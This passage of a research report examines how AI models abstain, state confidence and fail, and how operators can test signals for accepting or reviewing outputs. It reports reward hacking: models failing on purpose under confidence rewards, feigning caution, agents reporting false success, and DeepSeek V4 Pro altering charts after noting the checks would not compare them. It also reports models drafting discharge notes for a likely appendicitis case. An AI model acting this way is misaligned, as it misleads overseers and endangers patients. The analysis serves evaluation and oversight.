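Deleting the correct option guarantees that every remaining choice is wrong, without requiring expert judgement about the case. But the description of the patient is still complete. The test shows whether a model will reject a list of wrong answers, but reveals little about whether it notices missing facts or knows the limits of its knowledge. A model may work out the right diagnosis, fail to find it on the list and pick the nearest option, as students learn to do in exams. Some of the remaining options may even be defensible second choices.

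Near misses can't be the whole explanation, though. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026), researchers also removed the right option, added an "I abstain" option, and presented the choice as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Models rarely chose to abstain even when the researchers hid the question.

The open-ended questions come closer to premature confidence as defined here, because many of them lacked information. The models' behaviour depended heavily on whether a question showed signs of danger. When an underspecified question showed no sign of urgency, they answered without seeking clarification 73–96% of the time. When an underspecified question might have been urgent, they failed to recommend appropriate care 5–36% of the time.

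The overall HealthBench average of 30% understates how often models answered prematurely, because it includes 250 questions that gave enough information for a direct answer to be correct. Without those questions, the average is about 42%. The ordinary prompt also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which may have discouraged models from asking questions.

Safety instructions reduced premature answers by 4–8 points on HealthBench and 9–20 points on the adversarial requests. Even with the instructions, models still answered prematurely on an average of 65% of the adversarial requests. When questions gave enough information, models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in 3.5% of cases with either prompt, so they had not become more evasive in general.

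Some of the adversarial failures look more like obedience than premature confidence. One request was for notes discharging a five-year-old with oral antibiotics despite strong signs of appendicitis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts. The request included the evidence they needed, and some of their replies named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis while still documenting the discharge.

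The models' ranking also changed from one test to another. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five on the exam questions and the best on the adversarial requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was best on the exams and second worst on HealthBench. An operator therefore can't assume that a model with a good abstention score on one kind of question will abstain well on another. The open-ended results are somewhat less certain because GPT-5.4 was the main judge and its own replies were among those it judged. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (κ = 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

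### How often leading models guess

Newer models still differ enormously in how often they decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

Guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

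On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The 59% figure means that when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining or answering in part. It is not the share of all questions the model got wrong, because the denominator leaves out the questions it got right. A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore have a higher rate with the same number of errors. If two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, but one gets 80 right and the other 50, their guessing rates are 50% and 20%.

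Someone reading a model's answers would rather know how many are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is enough to work out the errors for some models. This score is in the k = 1 column of the table. The other two columns apply the abstention rule's scoring to the same answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of given answers that are wrong | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
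|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 65 | 48 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 6% | 58 | 54 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 48 | 46 | 42 |

These numbers are approximate because they come from rounded figures, and the share in the fourth column ignores partial answers. The Claude models are ahead when there is no penalty for errors and far behind when each error deducts three points. They might have declined more often if the instructions had set a heavier penalty, so the last column reflects the answers they gave rather than the best they could do.

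A high guessing rate also doesn't show whether the model sets its threshold too low or can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

Abstention on this benchmark has improved a lot in a year, though not steadily. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models' net scores were only slightly above 0, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 54 on the revised questions. On the earlier questions, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. An operator who relies on a model to decline would need to retest it after each update.

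Scoring has begun to change as Kalai and colleagues wanted. In the main index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% and avoiding guesses for 5%. The 5% weight has a larger effect than its size suggests. If it applies to 100% minus the guessing rate, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its score by answering one more question only if its chance of being right were above about 58%.

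For a separate index, Artificial Analysis (2026) added an option to decline, worded in ten different ways, to its multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam. Varying the wording matters because a model could learn to pick one familiar phrase without getting better at identifying questions it can't answer.

### Waiting for more evidence

An agent can also decline temporarily, when more evidence is coming. *Calibrated Confidence Is Hard to Beat*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied this with quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time. Players earn more points for answering early but risk being wrong. The paper compared four ways of deciding when GPT-4o should answer, using 150 questions that people wrote to be difficult for machines.

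Three of the rules accumulated evidence from clue to clue. They were inspired by the drift-diffusion model, a theory that primates make decisions by accumulating noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary. One rule tracked how well repeated answers from the AI model agreed, another chose the stopping point that should maximise points over time, and the third took account of contradictions. The fourth rule, a single line, was to answer once the AI model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

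| Rule | Mean points |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence above a threshold | 9.84 |
| Accumulated agreement between answers | 7.41 |
| Stopping point chosen to maximise the rate of reward | 6.87 |
| Accumulation with a check for contradictions | 6.32 |

The simple rule's lead was too large to be due to chance. The paper attributes the lead to better calibration. Stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.051, compared with 0.142 for accumulated agreement. The more serious problem with agreement was that repeated answers agreed early on plausible but wrong names. A higher threshold would correct for scores that were merely too high, but no threshold can separate wrong names from right ones if both get the same amount of agreement.

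Meyer and colleagues found the same weakness on trivia, where stated confidence also did better than agreement between attempts. Both experiments used short factual questions, and GPT-4o is an old model. A confidence threshold would have been much less useful on the software repairs that Kaddour and colleagues studied, where stated confidence hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones.

### Declining a whole task

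An agent may also face a task that nobody could complete with the tools provided. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) builds such tasks by taking solvable ones from four existing datasets and hiding the tools they require. Making the environment harder wouldn't be enough, since an agent might still find another way to complete the task. The researchers tested nine models, working alone and in teams, and found that they had limited ability to recognise when a task had become impossible. Agents can keep reasoning and calling tools long after they can no longer succeed, and ordinary benchmarks, which reward persistence, don't penalise this.

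*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes what agents do instead of declining. When an instruction conflicted with what was on the screen, some invented buttons, filled in the wrong fields, skipped the impossible step or reported success early. The last two are especially hard to catch because the result can look like finished work.

Unlike a single question, a task consists of many steps, and an agent following the rule can accept each step on its own but decline the task as a whole. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right, every step clears the 75% threshold for k = 3. Its chance of getting all ten right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so it should decline the task.

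An agent can also try first and decline later. A failed attempt that the agent reports honestly wastes some time but doesn't mislead anyone, and it may leave behind a useful diagnosis or a partial repair. Let c be the cost of trying and d the share of failures that the agent notices and reports. If only unreported failures cost k, the expected value of trying is:

p − (1 − p)(1 − d)k − c

Trying is then worthwhile when:

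p > [(1 − d)k + c] / [1 + (1 − d)k]

With k = 3 and c = 0.05, an agent that never notices its failures should attempt only tasks it has at least a 76% chance of completing. An agent that reports 80% of its failures can attempt anything above 41%. For tasks like these, reporting failures honestly matters more than being cautious about which tasks to attempt. The formula assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. That isn't true if the agent has sent emails or deleted files along the way, so when a task involves actions like these, the agent needs to decline before it acts.

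A useful test would record when the agent declined, what it had already changed and whether it gave the right reason. It would also include a solvable version of every impossible task, because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of impossible tasks.

Hiding a tool tests only one reason to decline. Many hard tasks are possible for a skilled person but beyond the agent. The tester can't identify these tasks by looking at the tools, so they have to run the agent many times on each task to estimate how often it succeeds. At k = 3, with no credit for honest failure, the agent should decline a task it completes in two runs out of ten and attempt one it completes in nine.

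## Testing whether the signals survive training and incentives

A model may decline a question because it has detected that it would probably answer wrongly, or because training rewarded declining. Similarly, every signal in this report may stop predicting errors once developers train a model on it or operators use it to choose models and prompts.

Suppose an operator flags runs in which an agent settles on an answer early, and the developer then trains the agent to settle later. In this hypothetical, the number of flagged runs falls from 40 to 10 per 100 in each of three possible outcomes.

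| | Flagged runs that fail | Other runs that fail | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 36 |
| The agent improves | 6 of 10 (60%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 24 |
| The agent only looks careful | 6 of 10 (60%) | 30 of 90 (33%) | 36 |
| The flag loses its meaning | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 20 |

An agent that only looks careful fails as often as before, but the operator now catches 6 of its 36 failures instead of 24. In another outcome, the agent does better work, but flagged runs are no more likely to fail than others. The operator can't distinguish these outcomes by counting flags. An unchanged success rate shows that the agent only looks careful, but checking whether the flag still predicts failure requires comparing flagged and unflagged runs again after training.

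### How a confidence reward can pay for failure

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to analyse because simple algebra shows which behaviour a reward encourages. Let p be the model's chance of being right if it tries, c its stated confidence, and Y the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

The simplest reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, −(c − Y)². A model that tries its best and honestly states c = p earns on average:

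−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

At p = 0.7, the expected score is −0.21. A model that writes nonsense and states 0% confidence gets exactly 0, the highest possible score. Even a model that is right 99% of the time would do slightly better by failing on purpose.

Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive. The reward becomes Y − (c − Y)², and its average is:

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = 2pc − c²

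The expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². Deliberate failure still earns 0, so the model does best by trying and stating its real chance of success. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty to encourage better calibration, honest effort earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus penalty | Correctness minus twice the penalty | Deliberate failure, 0% confidence |
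|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0 |

More generally, if the developer multiplies the penalty by m, a model does better by failing on purpose when p is below 1 − 1/m. This is the abstention rule from the previous section with k = m − 1. Doubling the penalty therefore teaches a model to give up when p is below 50%, even if the developer didn't intend it.

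Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this exploit "confidence reward hacking". They also prove a test for rewards that make honest confidence the best policy. Such a reward is safe if, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Both earn 0 under the single penalty, but under the double penalty a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0, so the double penalty fails the test.

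They class the double-penalty reward as non-hackable when a model's chance of being right is above 25%, because above that point a slightly better chance always raises the average reward. This definition is easy to misread, since a model with a 40% chance still gains by giving up completely. They put the break-even point for giving up at 50%.

### Training for correctness and calibration together

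In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, using a reward equal to correctness minus a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They proved that it rewards both accuracy and honest confidence, and that a logarithmic penalty lacks this guarantee because it has no upper limit.

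The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For some of them, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question. They also tested the model on six other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Other datasets: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
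| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

RLCR kept almost all of the accuracy gain, so the model had not learned to fail on purpose. The RLCR model's confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whereas the confidence of the model trained only on correctness did no better than chance. On unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model's confidence distinguished them almost as well as on HotpotQA, but its calibration was much worse.

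Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the AUROC didn't rise only because the model learned to notice missing paragraphs. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same reward on similar questions. Its AUROC was 0.64 when both paragraphs were present, 0.67 when one was missing and 0.78 when both were missing. After training on correctness alone, the figures were between 0.51 and 0.53. Each group pools many different questions, so this isn't a within-task comparison.

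### What models did when failure paid

Tan and colleagues also trained models with rewards for failure. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA questions. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses in which the model declined to answer, as judged by another model.

| Reward | Both paragraphs present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54% / 1% | 29% / 12% | 11% / 27% |
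| Correctness only | 67% / 0% | 43% / 2% | 21% / 6% |
| Correctness minus penalty | 66% / 1% | 40% / 12% | 19% / 25% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 65% / 3% | 32% / 32% | 14% / 53% |
| Brier penalty alone | 2.5% / 93% | 0% / 95% | 0% / 95% |

The model declined nearly every question with the Brier penalty alone, but with the double penalty it declined mainly the harder ones, as the algebra predicts.

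Tan and colleagues show some of these answers from Qwen2.5-3B's last training step under the double penalty. On one question, the model named the same company in all eight attempts, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, it gave replies such as "Unknown" in all eight attempts, with 0% confidence. On a third, it gave up six times and answered "Hog" twice, once with 60% confidence and once with 70%.

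Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence makes the usual measures of confidence look better. Qwen2.5-3B's overall AUROC was 0.75 with the single penalty and 0.89 with the double penalty, and its ECE improved from 0.06 to 0.04, but its accuracy fell from 42% to 29%. Each "Unknown" counts as a failure and ranks below any correct answer given with more than 0% confidence, so a model can raise its AUROC by producing more of them. A developer who compared the two models only on AUROC and ECE would choose the one with almost a third fewer correct answers.

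The algebra shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but not whether a particular model will learn it in training. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 32% of the hardest third whether it was trained with the double penalty or on correctness alone, although giving up would have earned more reward on many of those problems. On DeepMath, a harder set, its accuracy with the double penalty fell below 0.1%, even on the easiest third, where training on correctness alone gave 53%. Qwen3-4B rarely declined to answer on DeepMath with the double penalty.

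Declining more often isn't necessarily bad either, since many operators would prefer "not enough information" to a guess when both paragraphs are missing. Training on correctness alone cut Qwen3-4B's refusals on those questions from 27% to 6%, which reflects the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. The single penalty left refusals at 25%, perhaps because it gives so little reward for trying when the model is unlikely to be right. At p = 0.1, an attempt with honestly stated confidence scores only 0.01 more on average than declining. A developer who wants the model to decline should choose the threshold deliberately and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

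### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

Gai and colleagues trained models on time to commitment instead. Their method, progressive confidence shaping, truncates the reasoning at six points to force an answer at each, then applies the weights described earlier (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5). It subtracts the result from the run's advantage, which measures how much better the run did than other attempts at the same problem. A positive result therefore penalizes the run, and a negative one rewards it.

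As in the Countdown experiments described earlier, a forced answer counts only if it is correct. Here are four invented runs:

| Run | Share correct at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 |
| Builds up to the right answer | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.70 |
| Comes close, then ends wrong | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0 | −0.20 |
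| Wrong from the start | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

For the run that builds up to the right answer, the sum is 0 + 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.06 − 0.24 − 0.50 = −0.70. The shaping term favours progress towards the right answer during the reasoning. It gives a run that commits to a wrong answer at once the same score as one that is right throughout. Immediate commitment to a wrong answer is the failure that worries operators most, and only the ordinary reward for correctness discourages it.

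The largest gain was on the hard version of Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. Accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary training to 61.1% with shaping. Given 128 attempts at each puzzle, the model solved 81.2% of them with shaping but only 24.0% with ordinary training, so the ordinarily trained model was mostly failing on the same puzzles every time.

Some of that gain came from giving partial credit to wrong runs that had come close. When Gai and colleagues applied the shaping only to runs that ended correctly, accuracy still rose by 24 points, so discouraging early answers seems to help by itself.

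The gains elsewhere were smaller. On the easy version of Countdown, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.4%, and on science questions it rose by 3 to 6 points in three Qwen3 models. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

Gai and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning disclosed more of what influenced their answers. They added misleading hints to mathematics problems and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged them. With shaping, the rate rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a set of school problems with larger numbers, so most hints still went unacknowledged. A program counted the acknowledgements by matching patterns in the text, so the increase doesn't show whether the hints had less effect on the answers.

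### Whether the measure still detects bad reasoning

Higher accuracy doesn't show that early settling is still a warning sign in the trained model. Gai and colleagues report that the share of hard Countdown runs with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, but most of that fall is just the rise in accuracy. Their checking procedure for this puzzle begins with a program that marks any wrong final expression as a flaw. The percentages fit samples of 200 runs in which every wrong answer counted as flawed:

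| Hard Countdown | Wrong answers | Correct answers with flaws | Total flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 183 | 4 of 17 (23.5%) | 187 (93.5%) |
| With shaping | 80 | 11 of 120 (9.2%) | 91 (45.5%) |

The correct answers are a better guide to reasoning quality, but 17 is too few for a firm comparison. The easy version provides better evidence because accuracy hardly changed. There, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 11.2% to 3.1%. On the science questions, it fell from 58.3% to 43.4% in the smallest model. The reasoning therefore probably improved, at least by the standards of the model that checked it.

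These comparisons are between different models. To test whether the measure still works within the shaped model, researchers would have to separate its runs that settle early from those that settle gradually, then check whether the early ones still contain more flaws. Gai and colleagues made that comparison for a Countdown model that had received only ordinary training, and the checker found flaws in 37.3% of its premature runs and 11.8% of the others. This result shows that the measure can still work after training on correctness, but not that it still works once it is part of the reward.

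A second measure not used in training would help, such as Boppana and colleagues' probe, which predicts the final answer from a model's internal activations. If truncation shows the shaped model settling on an answer later, but a newly trained probe can still predict that answer at the start, the training has probably changed what the model writes more than when it decides.

### Cheap imitations and how to expose them

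An agent can imitate each signal with less effort than the careful work it is supposed to indicate would take. Researchers have seen some of these imitations in experiments, though rewarding the signal was not always the cause.

| Imitation | Evidence so far | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning added for show | Observed when a prompt asked for it | Compare accuracy and flaws with a model that normally reasons |
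| Answers delayed to earn a reward | Possible, not shown | Use a measure left out of training |
| Needless questions | Observed under prompts; possible under a reward for questions | Include complete tasks, and vary the user's answers |
| Uniformly low confidence | Observed under prompts and in training | Compare successes and failures on the same task |
| Giving up on answerable questions | Observed under confidence rewards | Require an answer and count how many are right |

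Gai and colleagues found the first of these by accident. During ordinary training on Countdown, some versions of the model stopped writing reasoning and gave only the final equation. When the researchers told one of them to explain its thinking, its reasoning looked normal, but it solved only 59 of 100 puzzles, compared with 98 for a model that had kept reasoning throughout. The checker found 169 flaws in its reasoning and two in the other model's. Truncation detected much of the difference, with 55% of the runs with reasoning on request counted as premature, compared with 24% of the other model's runs.

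Deliberate delay would be harder to catch. Progressive confidence shaping gives no bonus to a run that has the answer from the start and a large bonus to one that builds up to it, so a model could earn more reward by filling its early reasoning with false starts. An agent could similarly open irrelevant files before its first edit, which would satisfy a monitor that only counts files. The operator could check whether the final patch depends on anything in those files.

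An agent can earn a reward for clarifying questions, such as the one Trinh and colleagues used, while ignoring every answer, and Ask-F1 wouldn't reveal this. To test whether an agent uses the replies, an operator could run the same task twice and answer the same question differently each time, for example with "delete the old records" and then "archive them". If the finished work is the same both times, the agent ignored the answer. The test also needs some tasks that require no clarification, to catch an agent that always asks.

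Agents have an incentive to hedge uniformly because doing so earns part of the reward without any knowledge of the task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, and the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty.

| Stated confidence | Average reward | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 50% on every task | 0.25 | 0.50 |
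| 90% on easy tasks, 10% on hard ones | 0.41 | 0.90 |

Half of the possible gain comes from lowering every estimate to the base rate, and this same shift explained much of the improvement in Hathidara's experiment. The other half requires telling the tasks apart. Even the AUROC of 0.90 in the last row comes entirely from recognising hard tasks.

Tan and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in several training runs of Qwen2.5-3B, including one with the single penalty. Average confidence settled near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising. In one answer, the model wrote that a source directly supported its conclusion but gave a confidence of 10. The researchers think it had probably read the 0–100 scale as 0–10. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs from the same starting point. An operator who looked only at the number would have thought the model was cautious,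 but comparing it with the written explanation would have revealed the error.

An operator can cause similar problems without training anything. Trying ten prompts and keeping the one that produces the fewest flags also favours prompts that hide the warning signs. It is safer to choose the prompt with the fewest failures on tasks with known outcomes, then test the flags again on other tasks.

### Cheating and invented answers

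Training that rewards the appearance of success could affect several kinds of behaviour at once. In August 2026, researchers studying why models fake success on agentic tasks reported that models which cheat more often also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions. The cheating included writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. One impossible question was how to convert a time to seconds with a command-line tool that doesn't exist.

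The correlation across models was statistically significant, but the researchers call it weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff. They caution that something else, such as the developer's priorities, could cause models both to invent answers and to cheat on agentic tasks. A company that puts less effort into honesty might release a model that does both, even if neither behaviour leads to the other. A more direct test would be to train a model to stop inventing answers and then measure whether it also cheats less.

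If the correlation holds, a short set of impossible questions could be a quick first check when choosing between models. It would be much less useful for choosing between one model's outputs, because a model that often invents answers may still have done a particular task honestly.

The same researchers found that whether DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. In one run, it had to make a charting program faster without changing the charts. It noted in its reasoning that the automatic checks would not compare the charts, changed how they looked to meet the speed target, and marked the work as ready. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs when the researchers repeated the situation. Still, a signal validated only under obvious supervision may not work as well in ordinary use, so tests should include tasks on which the agent has no reason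 to expect a check.

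## Deciding which outputs to accept, retry or send to a person

A signal that predicted errors in a published experiment may fail for an operator with a different agent, prompts or tasks. The operator has to test it on their own runs before letting it decide anything, in this order:

1. Collect runs with known outcomes on the kind of task the agent will do, with several attempts at each task where possible. Grade them by a method the agent can't influence, such as hidden tests or expert review.
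2. Record the signals for every run before looking at its outcome. Note the model version, harness and prompt as well.
3. Check whether each signal adds anything to a baseline that knows only the task's difficulty and the run's length.
4. Choose a threshold from the costs of an error and of a review.
5. Test the threshold on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps.

### Beating the baseline

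The third step can rule out signals that look strong. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs from three simulated environments. The table compares the agents' stated confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC of step number and length | AUROC of trained confidence | AUROC of confidence after removing their effect |
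|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Confidence beat the simple predictor only on WebShop, but it added some information that the predictor lacked in all three environments. An operator can check for this by fitting the predictor with and without confidence and scoring both versions on new tasks. Comparing attempts at the same task controls for difficulty more directly.

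The graded runs can also be used to estimate an agent's chance of success, as in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026). On AppWorld, the simulated apps described earlier, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with an average of 0.72 for stated confidence. The method leaves out step counts because they predict failure for spurious reasons.

### A thousand runs

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and succeeds in 300. An operator accepts the runs that a signal leaves unflagged.

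| | Signal with AUROC 0.85 | Signal with AUROC 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 539 of 700 (77%) | 399 of 700 (57%) |
| Successes flagged by mistake | 69 of 300 (23%) | 129 of 300 (43%) |
| Runs accepted | 392 | 472 |
| Accepted runs that are right | 231 (59%) | 171 (36%) |

The weaker signal barely improves on accepting everything, which would give 30%. Even the stronger one leaves 161 wrong outputs among those accepted.

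These rates assume that the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, with the threshold halfway between their averages. If d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2), and the share of failures caught = Φ(d/2)

An AUROC of 0.85 gives d = 1.47 and a catch rate of 77%.

Signals with the same AUROC can differ a lot at a strict threshold, because AUROC covers all thresholds and a strict accuracy target depends only on the highest scores. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared eight ways of scoring a 2-billion-parameter model's answers, almost all to reading-comprehension questions. Four of the methods had an AUROC of 0.80. When 95% of the accepted answers had to be correct, between 9% and 23% of answers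 could be accepted using those four. The best method, a small classifier that read the model's internal state, had an AUROC of 0.88 and allowed 62% to be accepted.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to pay for a review. Let q be the chance that an output is correct, L the loss from an undetected error, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that the output is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the output costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when:

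q < 1 − r − c/L

If a review costs $10, an error costs $50 and reviewers catch every error, the operator should review any output with less than an 80% chance of being correct. If 10% of outputs are still wrong after review, the threshold falls to 70%, because review prevents fewer errors.

The next table applies these costs to the 1,000 runs, using the stronger signal and assuming reviewers make no mistakes. It leaves out the cost of redoing failed work.

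| Cost of an undetected error | Accept everything | Review everything | Signal, halfway threshold | Signal, threshold from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $14,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 | $9,000 |
| $50 | $35,000 | $10,000 | $14,100 | $9,700 |

When an error costs $50, using the halfway threshold costs more than reviewing everything. The rule instead accepts only about 73 runs, 64 of them correct, and saves 3%. The weaker signal saves almost nothing at either error cost, even with the best threshold.

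The saving is small because the agent usually fails, so most runs need a review anyway. If the agent succeeded 80% of the time and each error cost $50, accepting everything and reviewing everything would each cost $10,000, and using the stronger signal would cut that to about $5,700. A signal saves the most when those two policies would otherwise cost about the same. On very hard tasks, its main use may be choosing which runs to retry.

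The rule also depends on reviewers having time for every output it sends them. When they don't, the riskiest output is not always the best one to check first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it, and how much effort the review would take.

### What recalibration and 100 tasks can tell an operator

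The cost rule works only if q is a real probability. Recalibration corrects the level of an agent's estimates but not their ranking. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, Platt scaling cut the best method's expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006.

After rescaling, all eight methods had a calibration error of 0.02 or less, but they still differed greatly in how many answers could be accepted with a 90% accuracy target. The share was 86% with the best method and zero with the model's own stated confidence. The model had used only eight different confidence values across 10,705 answers, which left few places to put a threshold.

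An operator can also skip recalibration and choose the threshold by counting past errors above each score. Testing the threshold on the same runs used to choose it overstates its accuracy. For one of the scoring methods, a threshold set for 97% accuracy reached 94.2% on answers not used to choose it, so the error rate was nearly twice the target.

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 tasks, one run each and 30 successes, a standard approximation gives these 95% intervals:

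| Measured AUROC | Interval with 100 tasks | Interval with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.48–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |
| 0.85 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.82–0.88 |

A hundred tasks are enough to recognise a strong signal but not to tell a weak one from guessing, so the results of Kaddour and colleagues, with 100 tasks per model, leave much unresolved. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks provide less information than 1,000 separate tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Analysts should therefore calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of individual runs.

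Estimates for the accepted runs are even less certain. The stronger signal would accept about 39 of 100 runs, and if 23 of those were right, the true share of correct runs among those accepted could plausibly be from 43% to 74%. An operator would need 59 accepted runs without an error to be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of accepted runs are wrong (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The number of past cases also limits formal guarantees. The method in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) can't certify an error level below 1/(n + 1) from n past cases, so with 82 cases the limit is 1.2%, however good the agent is.

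### Retrying at the end or stepping in midway

An operator can also give a doubtful task back to the agent. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods on their web-research and expert questions:

- Reflection during the run comes from Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. When stated confidence falls below 80%, the agent pauses, considers its own stated doubts and chooses a new action.
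- Retrying after the run comes from *BrowseConf*. When final confidence is below 90%, the agent starts again and has to find a different answer, with up to ten attempts in all.

Retrying was more accurate for a similar number of steps, counting those spent on reflection and on every retry. This held for both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Accuracy also kept rising as the researchers allowed more retries. This fits their finding that confidence is a weak predictor of the outcome until the end of a research run.

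The two methods differ in more than timing, since retrying also gives the agent a fresh start and rules out its earlier answer. Li and colleagues did not report a control that restarted runs regardless of confidence, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from the timing of the signal.

The original BrowseConf experiments give a better idea of the cost. Their thresholds came from a separate set of questions.

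| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote of ten | Retry when unsure (average attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | 33.8% | 47.5% | 54.5% (3.9) |
| gpt-oss-120b, Chinese version | 38.0% | 50.5% | 54.0% (2.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | 29.5% | 36.7% | 41.8% (5.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese version | 51.1% | 59.9% | 54.3% (3.7) |

In three of the four cases, retrying beat a vote among ten attempts and used far fewer attempts. In the fourth, DeepSeek did better when it restarted without having to avoid its earlier answer, reaching 59.2% in an average of 3.4 attempts. Ruling out an earlier answer may do harm when the answer was right but the agent doubted it.

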